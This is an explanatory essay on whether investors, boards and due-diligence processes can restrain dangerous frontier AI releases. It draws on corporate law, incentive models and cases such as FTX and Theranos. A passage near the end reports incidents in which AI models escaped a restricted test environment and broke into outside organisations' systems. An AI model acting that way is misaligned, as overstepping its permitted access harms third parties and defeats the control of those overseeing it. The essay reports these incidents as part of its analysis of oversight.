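# Investors and Boards as a Safety Check on Companies with Frontier AI

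## How could an investor or a board stop a dangerous AI release?

Companies that build artificial intelligence at scale mostly rely on money from investors. In return, investors get shares, information about the company and often a say in who sits on its board of directors, the small group with legal authority over the business. The powers of investors and directors might protect the public from dangerous technology, though they weren't created for that purpose. A company that has to satisfy its investors and board can't always do what its chief executive wants.

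A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A developer can release one by letting customers use it over the internet, or by publishing its parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone with the hardware can run or alter. Either kind of release is dangerous if it could seriously harm people outside the company, for instance by helping attackers break into hospital networks.

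### How a company raises money

Founders usually start with their own savings and then ask people they know. Friends and family typically put in $10,000 to $50,000, according to *Early-Stage Investors* (2024), a guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Angel investors, who are wealthy individuals backing young businesses, together put in $200,000 to $400,000 per deal. Larger sums come from venture capital (VC) funds, which invest in young private companies in return for shares and contractual rights. VC funds often invest in the same company repeatedly, until it sells shares to the public or another company buys it.

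A company raises this money in funding rounds, in which several investors invest on similar terms within a set period. The seed round comes first, followed by Series A for a company with a working idea and some customers, Series B for one that is expanding, and Series C and later rounds for one preparing to list on a stock exchange.

Each funding round changes who owns the company. In an example from the SEC's glossary (2024), the parties value a company at $1 million before an investor puts in $250,000. The company is then worth $1.25 million, and the investor owns 20%. If the company also sells 20% in the next round, the founders' share falls from 80% to 64% and the earlier investor's from 20% to 16%. After four such rounds, the founders hold about 41%. A capitalization table, or cap table, lists who owns how much.

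An investor can own most of a company without controlling it, because shares come in classes with different rights. VC funds usually buy preferred stock, whose holders get paid before ordinary shareholders if someone buys the company. It may also let them name particular directors or approve major transactions. Founders with enough bargaining power can insist on terms that keep them in control of the board or shareholder votes, however much money others invest.

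Shareholders' voting power can differ greatly from their financial stake, as it does at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes a single share for a company that Anthropic's co-founders organised. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no claim on profits. Another class of shares, which strategic business partners mostly hold, normally has no votes.

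### What directors do, and for whom

Anthropic, like many American companies, is incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs its board. Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, places a company's business under the management or direction of its directors. Shareholders elect directors and vote on some major transactions, such as mergers, but not on product launches. Directors rarely run the company day to day. They appoint a chief executive, oversee that person's work and can dismiss them.

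Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. A venture capitalist on the board owes the same duties as any other director. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally defer to directors who act loyally and carefully. The rule protects a board that holds a model back for six months about as much as it protects one that approves the launch.

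How far directors may consider the public's interests depends on the type of company. In a conventional Delaware corporation, they may weigh other people's interests only where doing so advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). A board can still refuse a dangerous release, but it has to justify the refusal by the risk to the company's own prospects, such as from lawsuits, lost customers or a regulator's response.

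A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. Section 365 of the Delaware Code also requires them to balance the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, compared this form with an ordinary company, using the sale of Twitter as an example. He said Elon Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation would have had more room to refuse.

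A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of directors of public benefit corporations on July 29, 2026, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues, 2026). The form also has a gap that matters for safety, because under section 365 the public benefit provisions create no duty to any particular person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Directors may put the hospital's patients ahead of profit, but if they don't, those provisions give the patients no claim against them.

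A company of either type can be private or listed. A private company sells its shares to selected investors, who negotiate for information and rights. A listed company sells shares to anyone through a stock exchange and must report regularly to the SEC. Its shareholders are usually too numerous and scattered for each to get a board seat, but they can sell their shares at any time. Anthropic became a listed company on November 19, 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). OpenAI filed confidential papers for a listing in June but didn't commit to a date, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

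### Two kinds of frontier-capable firm

A frontier-capable firm may train a frontier model itself, which is extremely expensive. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. No founder's savings would cover that, so a developer of this size needs outside investors or a very rich parent company.

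A firm can also be frontier-capable without training a model. A team of three could pay by use for a developer's model, or download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. For such a firm, a release means launching a product or an autonomous agent, and the agent may be able to do most of what the developer's own products can. Some of these firms take venture capital. Others grow on revenue or the founders' own money and have no outside shareholders. The SEC's *2025 OASB Staff Report* (2025) lists self-funding among the common sources of early money.

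A large developer has plenty of funders, but they are a safety check only if they can and will restrain it. A small firm may have no funders to restrain it. If the firm rents its model, the developer can at least cut off access, but nobody can take back a model the firm has downloaded.

### One release, three possible checks

Suppose a private developer has just finished training a model, and tests show that it can break into hospital networks with little human help. A rival is about to launch a similar model, and the chief executive wants to release in three weeks. The company has $600 million in the bank and spends $50 million a month. Its board has five members: two founders, two independent directors and a partner from the venture capital fund that led the last funding round, fourteen months ago.

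Before that round closed, the fund investigated the company, a process called due diligence. The fund's lawyers and analysts reviewed legal and financial documents, worked through a checklist and questioned the managers. They could not have found the dangerous model, which didn't exist yet, but they could have asked how the company tests for dangerous abilities and who has authority to halt a launch. If the answers were poor, the fund could have declined to invest, or invested only on the condition that the board approve every major release. After investing, the fund lost that bargaining power until the company next needed to raise money.

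From then on the fund has to rely on control rights, an investor's powers over a company: board seats, votes, vetoes, and the choice to withhold the next round of money. The partner on the board can argue for delay and vote for it, but needs two of the other four directors to agree. If the chief executive treats the launch as routine business, there may be no vote, and the partner may read about the launch in the news. The fund's veto over major transactions probably won't help, since such vetoes typically cover things like selling the company or issuing new shares. The fund can threaten to stay out of the next round, but at its current rate of spending the company can last twelve months without new money. The threat therefore puts little pressure on the company to stop a launch that is three weeks away, and even less if other funds are waiting to invest.

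Reputation is a check that needs no contract, and it applies from the first meeting with investors until long after the release. The chief executive may hold the model back for fear that a scandal would drive away customers, staff and future funders. The fund also has a reputation to protect. But much of the penalty comes only after the harm has become public. Before the release, reputation protects the hospitals only to the extent that the people deciding expect to be found out and to suffer for it.

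A company with the same capability might instead be run by three founders who have stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and live off subscriptions. It has no investors, so nobody has performed due diligence, and the founders are the only board members. They have a reputation, but it is only a few months old, and they could start again under another name.

### What a check needs in order to work

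In the developer's case the fund could fail for quite different reasons: it might never hear of the test results, or hear of them and lose the vote. For any check to stop a dangerous release, whoever does the checking has to meet four conditions:

1. They know of the danger, which means more than knowing that AI carries risks in general. Someone has to have tested this model, and the result has to reach them.
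2. They have a reason to care, whether financial, legal or moral.
3. They have the power to stop the release, or enough influence over someone who does.
4. They can act in time, before the model is out. For an open-weight model this condition is especially strict, because publication can't be undone.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 24%. This figure is only an illustration, because the conditions aren't independent in practice. For example, a director with more power can demand more information. The conditions also have to be met by one person, or by people who talk to each other. An engineer who knows about the danger and cares but has no power can't act as a check, and neither can a fund that has the votes but hasn't heard about the danger.

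Investors have the most trouble with the second condition, because any protection they give the public is a by-product of guarding their own money. A VC fund manages money for its own investors, called limited partners, and aims to sell its shares at a profit, usually within about ten years. Its managers commonly keep around 20% of the gains. If the fund fears that the hospital-hacking model will bring ruinous lawsuits, it may block the release, which also protects patients. But if it expects the model to earn more than any harm will cost the company, it has no financial reason to block the release.

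Some investors may care about safety for its own sake, but few seem to have a public policy on it. Adekoya (2025) reviewed four prominent American VC firms and found that few VC firms have explicit public AI safety policies. This is weak evidence, because the source is a student's literature review that relied largely on public statements, and a fund could ask hard questions in private without publishing a policy.

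### How much power do investors have over AI developers?

The third condition has long been disputed. A common explanation for the race among AI developers is that executives know the risks, but a for-profit company has to keep building or lose its investors' funding. On this view, investors already have great power over developers and use it to speed them up. This is partly right, because companies that pursue profit attract capital in the first place and are less likely to go bankrupt. But these pressures work on average and over years, so investors who influence a developer's general direction may not be able to influence a particular launch. In the short run, investors often fail to stop the companies they own from ruining themselves, as the backers of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX found in 2022.

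Amazon and Google have put billions into Anthropic, and some people also argue that this is evidence of control, because the two companies would hardly have invested so much if Anthropic were free to pause for a year and wreck the value of their stakes. But investors do sometimes buy shares that could well go to zero, if the possible gain is large enough.

Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that the power lies with staff instead, because people who can extend the frontier are so scarce that losing them could be fatal to an AI developer. It recalls how OpenAI employees got their dismissed chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave en masse. Funders can have similar informal power, even without voting rights, if a company expects to need their money again.

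Companies differ greatly in how badly they need that money. Mowshowitz estimated that Anthropic still had $131 billion of its $141 billion on hand in October 2026. He also expected the founders to keep running the company indefinitely through their special share, even though a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. With that much cash, Anthropic could for some time ignore a threat to withhold the next round, although its computing commitments are several times larger than its reserves. OpenAI looked more exposed. When it filed its papers in June, the analyst Nate Elliott told O'Brien that it had few other sources for the capital it needed.

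## When does protecting an investment also protect the public?

An investor who expects to lose money from a dangerous release has a reason to oppose it. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the damage the investor would have to pay for, and the law limits that amount.

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a company owes its victims more than it owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims divide what is left. The shareholders keep their houses, savings and other shares. Without this rule, few people would buy shares in a company they don't run. But once the harm is large enough to bankrupt the company, further harm costs its owners nothing. It becomes external harm, meaning harm that the company doesn't pay for and that falls on people who are neither owners nor customers.

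*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how such a ceiling affects behaviour. A party is judgment proof if it can't pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability just like one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In Shavell's model, a person chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. A person who is liable for any accident but has only y to lose minimises x + p(x)y instead. When y is smaller than L, this person takes too little care, and if y is small enough, they take none.

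The ceiling also encourages people to start activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The problem is milder where the law makes people pay only if they were careless, because taking proper care then frees them from liability.

Insurance could help, but judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy it unless the law requires them to. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. An AI developer that wanted insurance also might not find enough. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

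### How much risk should shareholders accept?

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion. Releasing a new model early would add $5 billion to its value, but with probability p the release would instead cause an accident that destroys the company and costs outsiders a further $2 trillion. Shareholders gain on average if 5(1 − p) is greater than 100p, so p must be below 5/105, or about 4.8%. Society also gains the $5 billion if there is no accident, but an accident costs it $2.1 trillion, so it gains on average only if p is below 5/2105, or about 0.24%.

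Shareholders have a financial reason to accept every risk between those two limits, and the public has a reason to refuse it. At a risk of 2%, for instance, the release is worth an average of $2.9 billion to shareholders and costs society about $37 billion. The company also has too little reason to make the model safer. More testing that cut the risk from 2% to 1% would be worth up to about $21 billion to society, but only about $1 billion to shareholders.

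Competition widens the gap between the risk shareholders should accept and the risk society should accept. If holding the model back would let a rival take $10 billion of the company's value, shareholders should accept up to about a 14% risk of an accident. Society's limit hardly changes, because most of the $10 billion would move from one company to another. The exception is when the rival's release would cause the same accident anyway, which a company in a race can always argue.

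These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the risk of a new kind of accident to a fraction of a percent. But the gap is so wide that even a rough estimate can put shareholders and the public in conflict. If the company's experts estimate the risk at about 1%, shareholders should want the release, but the public should not.

### Why venture funds want more risk than founders do

The 4.8% limit assumes an investor who cares only about the average result. Founders often have reason to be more cautious, because most of their wealth is in one company. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) models a founder who values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. Such a founder, with everything in the $100 billion company, would accept the early release only if the risk were below about 2.4%. That is half the shareholders' limit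 but still ten times the public's, because the founder is protecting only their own money.

Venture funds can take far more risk, because a few of their investments earn most of the money. Broughman and Wansley cite data from a large investor in such funds, in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds also had more failures than other funds. If a fund puts equal sums into twenty start-ups and nineteen fail, but one returns sixty times what the fund put into it, the fund triples its money.

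Fund managers' pay adds to this, because they get 20% of the gains but don't share the losses. Suppose a fund has just bought 5% of the $100 billion company and has no profits elsewhere. A successful early release would earn its managers $50 million. An accident would take away no profit share, because they haven't earned any yet, though it could hurt their reputations and future fees. Managers who bought the same stake at a tenth of the price have $900 million of profit share to lose, so they should accept at most about a 5.3% risk of an accident. The newest investors in an expensive company may therefore have the weakest reason for caution.

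For thirty years, most scholars described venture capitalists as monitors who supply money in stages, sit on boards and replace founders who do badly. Broughman and Wansley think this account reverses the two sides' attitudes to risk, because funds want more risk and founders are reluctant to take it. They describe an unwritten bargain in which founders pursue strategies that could bring either enormous growth or collapse. In return, the fund lets them sell some shares early, protects their jobs when the company struggles and helps them find a soft landing if it fails.

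Close monitoring would get in the way of this bargain. Founders may turn down a fund known for dismissing chief executives and choose one whose terms leave them in control, even if supervision would make the company more valuable. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of start-ups where investors controlled the board after the Series A round fell from 37% to 10%.

One of Broughman and Wansley's cases is Zenefits, an insurance start-up. Its chief executive planned to hire 20 sales staff, and the venture capitalist on the board replied that the target should be five times higher. Zenefits also knowingly let unlicensed staff sell insurance until regulators began to investigate. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, advises fast-growing companies to "let fires burn", meaning they should neglect long-term risks until those risks threaten the company's survival. This may be sensible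 advice for a problem like a clumsy sign-up page, but a model that can break into hospital computer systems may endanger patients long before it threatens the company.

The evidence for the bargain is indirect. Broughman and Wansley can't observe what funds tell founders in private, so they rely on public statements and well-known cases. Others offer a simpler explanation for the decline in monitoring, which is that investors have so much money that they must compete for promising founders. Which explanation is right matters little to the public, because funds monitor less either way. Under Broughman and Wansley's model, funds monitor least where results are most extreme, founders are hardest to replace and funds compete hardest, which seems to describe AI. Even a fund that monitors closely is mainly looking for managers who waste or steal its money, not for dangers to outsiders.

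### Owners who hold shares in everything

Other investors have more reason to care about outsiders. An index fund buys shares in every company in a market index. If an AI accident shuts down hospitals, banks and ports, the fund loses money on its shares in all the companies that suffer. Someone who owns only the AI company's shares doesn't bear those losses, so the fund has an additional reason to prevent the accident.

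Scholars developed this argument mostly with climate change in mind. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, doubts that the idea works in practice but calls it "quite compelling". In a survey that Tallarita cites, 48% of 861 finance academics, professionals and officials named institutional investors among the three most important means of getting companies to cut carbon emissions.

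Suppose a diversified investor owns 5% of every listed company, including the AI company. If a tenth of the $2 trillion in outside damage falls on listed companies, the investor bears 5% of that tenth, or $10 billion. A successful release earns the investor $250 million, and an accident costs $15 billion, including the $5 billion stake in the AI company. The release is worthwhile for the investor only if the risk of an accident is below 0.25/15.25, or about 1.6%. At a risk of 3%, the investor should try to stop a release that the company's other shareholders want.

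But 1.6% is still almost seven times the public's limit. To match that limit, the owner would have to bear 5% of all the outside damage. No portfolio can do that, because much of the damage falls on things that nobody can buy shares in. If a patient dies because a hospital's computers are down, share prices barely move. Tallarita makes the same point about climate change, where index funds lose money from the damage to large corporations but not from the damage to small firms or consumers. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but account for only 8% of the revenues behind BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

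Investors also give less weight to harm in the distant future. Tallarita argues that index funds probably discount it at close to the stock market's average rate of 7% a year, while most experts recommend 1% to 3% for climate damage. Damage of $2 trillion in thirty years counts as $1.1 trillion today at a 2% rate, but about $260 billion at 7%.

Diversification can even make an owner bolder. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) points out that diversified investors encourage individual companies to take risks, because one failure does little harm to a large portfolio. An index fund also owns many of the AI company's customers and suppliers. Suppose the early release would add $50 billion to the value of other listed companies. The owner with 5% of everything would gain another $2.5 billion and should accept a risk of up to about 15%,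 while the public's limit would rise only to about 2.6%. This owner would take more risk than someone who owned only the AI company. For a technology that is useful to almost every company in the index, this is a serious weakness in the argument.

### Do diversified owners have the knowledge and the votes?

Owners of a listed AI company can read plenty about risk in general. The risk section of Anthropic's listing documents runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. An index fund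 also can't use a general warning to judge whether next month's model is more dangerous than the last one.

Even a well-informed owner may lack the votes to change a company's decisions. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has majority control with only 13.6% of the equity, and Anthropic's co-founders have their special share. An index fund can't buy shares in a private developer until the developer goes public. *Controlling Externalities* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2023) points out that founders with extra votes could sell most of their shares, spread their wealth across the economy and still keep control. They would then have a diversified owner's motives and the power to act on them. But in a sample of 25 large technology-focused firms, the controlling shareholders typically had between 50% and almost 100% of their wealth in their own company.

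Diversified owners can't use the courts to make up for this. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued the company's directors, arguing that they shouldn't raise Meta's profits at the expense of the wider economy because most stockholders are diversified. Laster (2024) dismissed the case, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, holding that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company. A company can write a broader duty into its charter. Even without one, a board may still choose to consider its diversified owners' other holdings, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

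That leaves persuasion and shareholder proposals, which are usually nonbinding resolutions that investors put to a vote. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that average support for these proposals rose to 27.9% in 2026, the highest in recent years. But the number of environmental and social proposals that reached a vote fell 47% from the year before, according to EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026). The SEC now proposes to rescind Rule 14a-8, the federal rule on shareholder proposals. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) urges Congress to oppose the change.

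Large investors sometimes act on AI. In June 2026, a group managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet, Google's parent company, to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services (Nolan, 2026, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*). Such pressure may improve a company's policies over the years, but it would be far too slow to stop a launch three weeks away.

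Fund managers also face conflicts of interest. Tallarita notes that one firm may run dozens of index funds whose interests differ. Blocking a release could help a fund that holds the whole market and hurt a technology fund under the same management. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that diversified investors would gain overall if their fund managers tried to protect the portfolio in this way.

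### Which dangers should investors catch?

Shareholders' interests match the public's when the company pays for the harm it does. Suppose an accident would cause $20 billion of damage, the victims could prove who was responsible, and the company, worth $100 billion, would have to compensate them in full. Shareholders and society would then have the same limit, 20%, and the same reason to pay for precautions.

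Now suppose the company publishes the model's parameters, and attackers use the model to do the same damage, but no one can show which model they used. The company may lose nothing, in which case its shareholders have no financial reason to refuse the release, whatever the risk to the public. If the company had kept the model on its own servers, its records might have linked the attack to a customer.

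How often an accident happens also matters. One with a 0.2% chance of happening each year has only about a 2% chance of happening during a venture fund's ten-year life, so most funds that ignore the danger will lose nothing by doing so. When a problem instead costs the company money every few months, investors can see the losses in its accounts and ask what it is doing about them.

Investors are likely to press an AI company about leaked customer data, billing errors and faulty products that lead to lawsuits. They have much less reason to stop a release when the main danger is a rare catastrophe, harm that nobody can trace to the company, or damage far beyond what it could pay.

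## Does due diligence find dangers before the money goes in?

Investors with good reason to avoid a danger still have to find it. Their best chance is usually just before they invest, when the company needs their money and has to answer their questions.

### What investors ask about

Few start-ups get as far as due diligence. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2019), in *How do venture capitalists make decisions?*, surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. For each investment it makes, a firm typically considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of about 25, begins formal due diligence on four or five, and makes an offer to one or two.

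As Aran and Packin explain in *Due Diligence Dilemma* (2025), a fund starts by reading the business plan, interviewing the founders and doing its own research. If it likes what it finds, it offers a term sheet, a mostly non-binding summary of the proposed deal. It then checks the company in more detail, often with outside professionals. The lead investor sends the company a list of documents to provide, the company puts them in an online data room, and the two sides discuss anything missing or unclear.

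In an early round, investors mainly check who owns the shares, whether the company owns its inventions, and whether the founders and key staff have good reasons to stay. In a later round the business is larger, so investors also check its accounts, debts, profit margins, possible lawsuits, and contracts with major customers and suppliers. In these checks, a danger to the public would mostly come up as a possible lawsuit.

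The average deal in the survey took 83 days to close, during which the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Firms that specialise in late-stage companies spent 184 hours and called 13 references. Those 184 hours are about four and a half working weeks for one person, which isn't long to examine a company with thousands of employees.

*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers et al., NBER, 2016) reports a survey of venture capital firms conducted from November 2015 to March 2016. When asked what mattered in choosing investments, 95% of firms named the management team, 83% the business model and 74% the product. Harm to outsiders was not among the eight factors in the results, though a firm might consider it as part of the product or business model. The survey also found that 44% said they often made decisions on gut feeling. These answers are too old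 to show how funds have adapted to AI.

A newer checklist, UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), starts with three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the company can give a live demonstration using inputs the investor chooses on the spot, what its gross margin on AI revenue is, and who its three biggest business customers are and what they use the product for every day. The full checklist then covers whether the AI is real or hidden human workers are doing the job. These are sensible questions for an investor worried that the product doesn't work, but they don't test whether it is dangerous, for example whether the model can break into hospital networks.

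### Why investors hurry

Investors spend less time on a deal when others want it too. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, used mobile phone location data to estimate how long investors and start-up employees spent meeting in person before about 22,000 American deals. When twice as many rival investors met a start-up, the eventual investor's meeting hours were 13% lower. When an investment firm had done twice as many recent deals per employee, its hours were 22% lower. The data miss phone calls and video meetings, so busy investors may have replaced some visits with calls.

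Deals with less due diligence had more extreme results, both good and bad, but in most of Fu and Taylor's tests they did no worse on average. A fund that owns many companies can accept this because it depends on a few great successes to offset its losses, but people harmed by one of the bad results can't offset theirs that way.

According to Aran and Packin, a founder with several offers during a boom can choose the fastest, and a slow fund may lose the deal, as well as later ones if founders start to think of it as difficult. Hard questions about finances or governance may also spoil the relationship with the founder, while talking about the founder's vision helps it. The hedge fund Tiger Global sometimes finished due diligence within days, and SoftBank's Vision Fund often committed billions after brief meetings. Before Uber listed in 2019, Morgan Stanley offered its richest clients a $475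 million fund of Uber shares while admitting to "limited due diligence".

Some investors save time by looking at who has already invested. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist at Benchmark, warned in 2016 against treating other investors' reputation "as a proxy for due diligence", and Aran and Packin call the practice proxy due diligence. The practice makes sense for a single fund, because checking is expensive and a respected fund has presumably done it already. But the respected fund may have relied on another investor, or may have done its checks two years ago, when the company was much smaller.

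Suppose five funds invest in a company, and each would have a 30% chance of spotting a serious problem if it looked. If all five look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is about 83%. If four rely on the fifth, the chance falls to 30%. If the fifth also relies on an earlier investor, none of the five looks. The same five names appear on the cap table in each case, and employees and customers may assume from them that someone has checked.

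The law gives funds little reason to investigate more thoroughly. Their contracts with their own investors usually excuse honest mistakes. Outsiders who sue a fund for assisting a fraud generally have to prove that the fund actually knew about it, although some courts have suggested that deliberately ignoring clear warnings could be enough. So a fund that never asked is usually safer legally than one that asked, got a bad answer and invested anyway.

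### FTX and Theranos

Fraud should be one of the easier dangers for investors to catch, because it threatens their own money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX raised over $2 billion from investors including Sequoia Capital, Tiger Global, SoftBank and BlackRock. When it collapsed, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing.

Aran and Packin point out that FTX had shown plenty of warning signs. It lacked proper accounts and controls to protect customers' money. Its financial officers were inexperienced, and former team members had raised concerns about how it handled funds. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also founded Alameda Research, a trading firm with close ties to FTX. Sequoia invested $214 million after what it called a "rigorous diligence process", and Tiger Global hired the consultants Bain & Co. to investigate before it invested $38 million. Aran and Packin think FTX's investors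 concentrated on its technology and market and overlooked the risk of fraud.

Outsiders exposed the problem. The news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked Alameda balance sheet, and the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its holdings of FTX's own digital token. Customers then rushed to withdraw money that FTX didn't have.

The Sequoia fund that lost $150 million on FTX had gains of about $7.5 billion on other companies, so the loss was about 2% of its gains. The money missing from customers' accounts was more than fifty times what the fund lost. Administrators later recovered up to $16.5 billion to repay customers, but only after a long and expensive bankruptcy.

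Due diligence worked better at Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Commentators whom Aran and Packin cite say that Silicon Valley's most experienced investors saw the warning signs early, and that nearly all the money came from people outside the technology industry. Google Ventures was among the firms that declined to invest. Its head, Bill Maris, said in 2015 that an employee had taken the test at a Walgreens pharmacy, and that it wasn't hard to see something might be wrong.

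But the investors who chose not to invest in Theranos protected only their own money, because the company raised money elsewhere and went on testing patients, some of whom got unreliable results. *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the company in October 2015 with help from former employees, and federal inspectors then found serious faults at one of its laboratories.

A fund that declines to invest stops a dangerous company only if the company can't raise the money elsewhere. Suppose ten funds consider a company and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one invests is still about 65%. As more funds examine the company, the chance rises that at least one will discover a danger, but so does the chance that at least one will invest anyway. A fund that discovers the danger could warn the others, but it can also decline quietly.

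### Would guidance or audits help?

Aran and Packin want the SEC to publish non-binding guidance on what reasonable due diligence involves, including its expectations for particular sectors. They suggest that industry bodies write a voluntary code, and that deals that are very large or in sensitive sectors include an independent audit or compliance review. Software could help funds check companies faster and monitor them between rounds. They would reserve prosecution for the worst cases.

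They oppose detailed mandatory rules, because funds might treat them as a formality and founders might take money from investors the rules don't cover. They point to Germany's Neuer Markt, a stock exchange that applied public-company rules to young firms and still suffered widespread fraud before it collapsed.

Guidance could make it easier for funds to slow down, because a fund is less likely to lose a deal by asking an awkward question if every other fund asks it too. A voluntary code would help less, because funds that ignored it could still offer founders a quicker deal. Audits would give investors evidence beyond the founder's word, but they can also fail. FTX had auditors, and both they and its investors were sued after it collapsed.

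The equivalent of an audit for an AI developer would be having outside specialists test its models for dangerous abilities. Aran and Packin's suggested minimum for due diligence covers financial statements, governance, legal compliance and the founders' backgrounds, but not these tests. Guidance for the AI sector could add them.

Monitoring between funding rounds may matter even more, because a model like the hospital-hacking one may not exist yet when a fund invests. But the software that Aran and Packin describe tracks things like cash flow and compliance, and it needs the company's permission to connect to its systems. As part of the deal, a developer could agree to send its investors safety test results in the same way.

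### Do investors ask about harm to outsiders?

Human rights organisations have studied investors' due diligence more than anyone else. Amnesty International judges investors by the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should find out whether their activities or business relationships harm people, and prevent or reduce the harm.

*Risky Business*, Amnesty International's 2021 survey of 50 large venture firms and three start-up accelerators, found only one firm, Atomico, with procedures that might meet this standard. Of the ten largest firms, two did some human rights due diligence, and the other eight showed no evidence of checking whether their investments could be linked to abuses.

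Two years later, Amnesty International and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre looked at ten large funds and two accelerators that had backed generative AI. According to Amnesty's *Silicon Shadows* (2023), only one of the twelve said it carried out human rights due diligence when deciding where to invest. Three had publicly committed to considering responsible technology in their investments.

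Like Adekoya's review, these surveys rely mostly on what firms publish. Only six firms replied to Amnesty's letters for the first survey, and none did for the second. Still, a firm that took such checks seriously could easily have said so, and the researchers wrote to the second group twice before publishing.

Venture investors themselves gave similar answers in a more recent survey. Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, and two partners questioned 56 of them between September 2025 and February 2026. Fehlinger's *Pioneering VC Survey* (2026) reports that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as good, and only 27% thought their firm had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*. Fewer than half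 included responsible AI in their due diligence, as UK Private Capital (2026) noted.

The true figures may well be lower, because Reframe Venture recruited respondents through its newsletter, and those who answered were probably more interested in the subject than most. About half of them expected their own investors to ask about responsible AI the next time they raised a fund, which could push them to do more. But those investors may not ask much. Pandian and Dunbar, of the investor network PRI, suspect that most checks on venture funds' environmental, social and governance practices are "light touch".

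### Who reviews an AI developer's safety tests?

A fund can ask careful questions about privacy and bias without asking whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. There is very little public evidence that any investor in a frontier AI developer has reviewed its dangerous-capability tests or safety policies before investing. Some may have done so under confidentiality agreements, but if so, they haven't said what they asked or whether the answers changed their decision.

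Angelo Calvello, a pension fund trustee and columnist for Institutional Investor, argued in 2026 that almost no large investors ask venture fund managers whether their due diligence covered safety. A pension fund that invests through a venture fund learns only what the fund's managers choose to share. His claim comes from an opinion column, but it fits the survey evidence.

Calvello points to two incidents from July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, and two of the three didn't know until Anthropic told them. If the developers' safety staff learned of these incidents only afterwards, an outside investor would have had little chance of foreseeing them.

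However, an investor can judge how well a company is prepared for accidents without predicting a particular one. Calvello suggests asking who outside the company can verify its controls, how quickly the fund would hear if one failed, who has authority to halt a deployment, and whether anyone has ever used that authority. The last question may be the most useful, because inventing a record of delayed launches is harder than writing a safety policy.

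### Deals that nobody hears about

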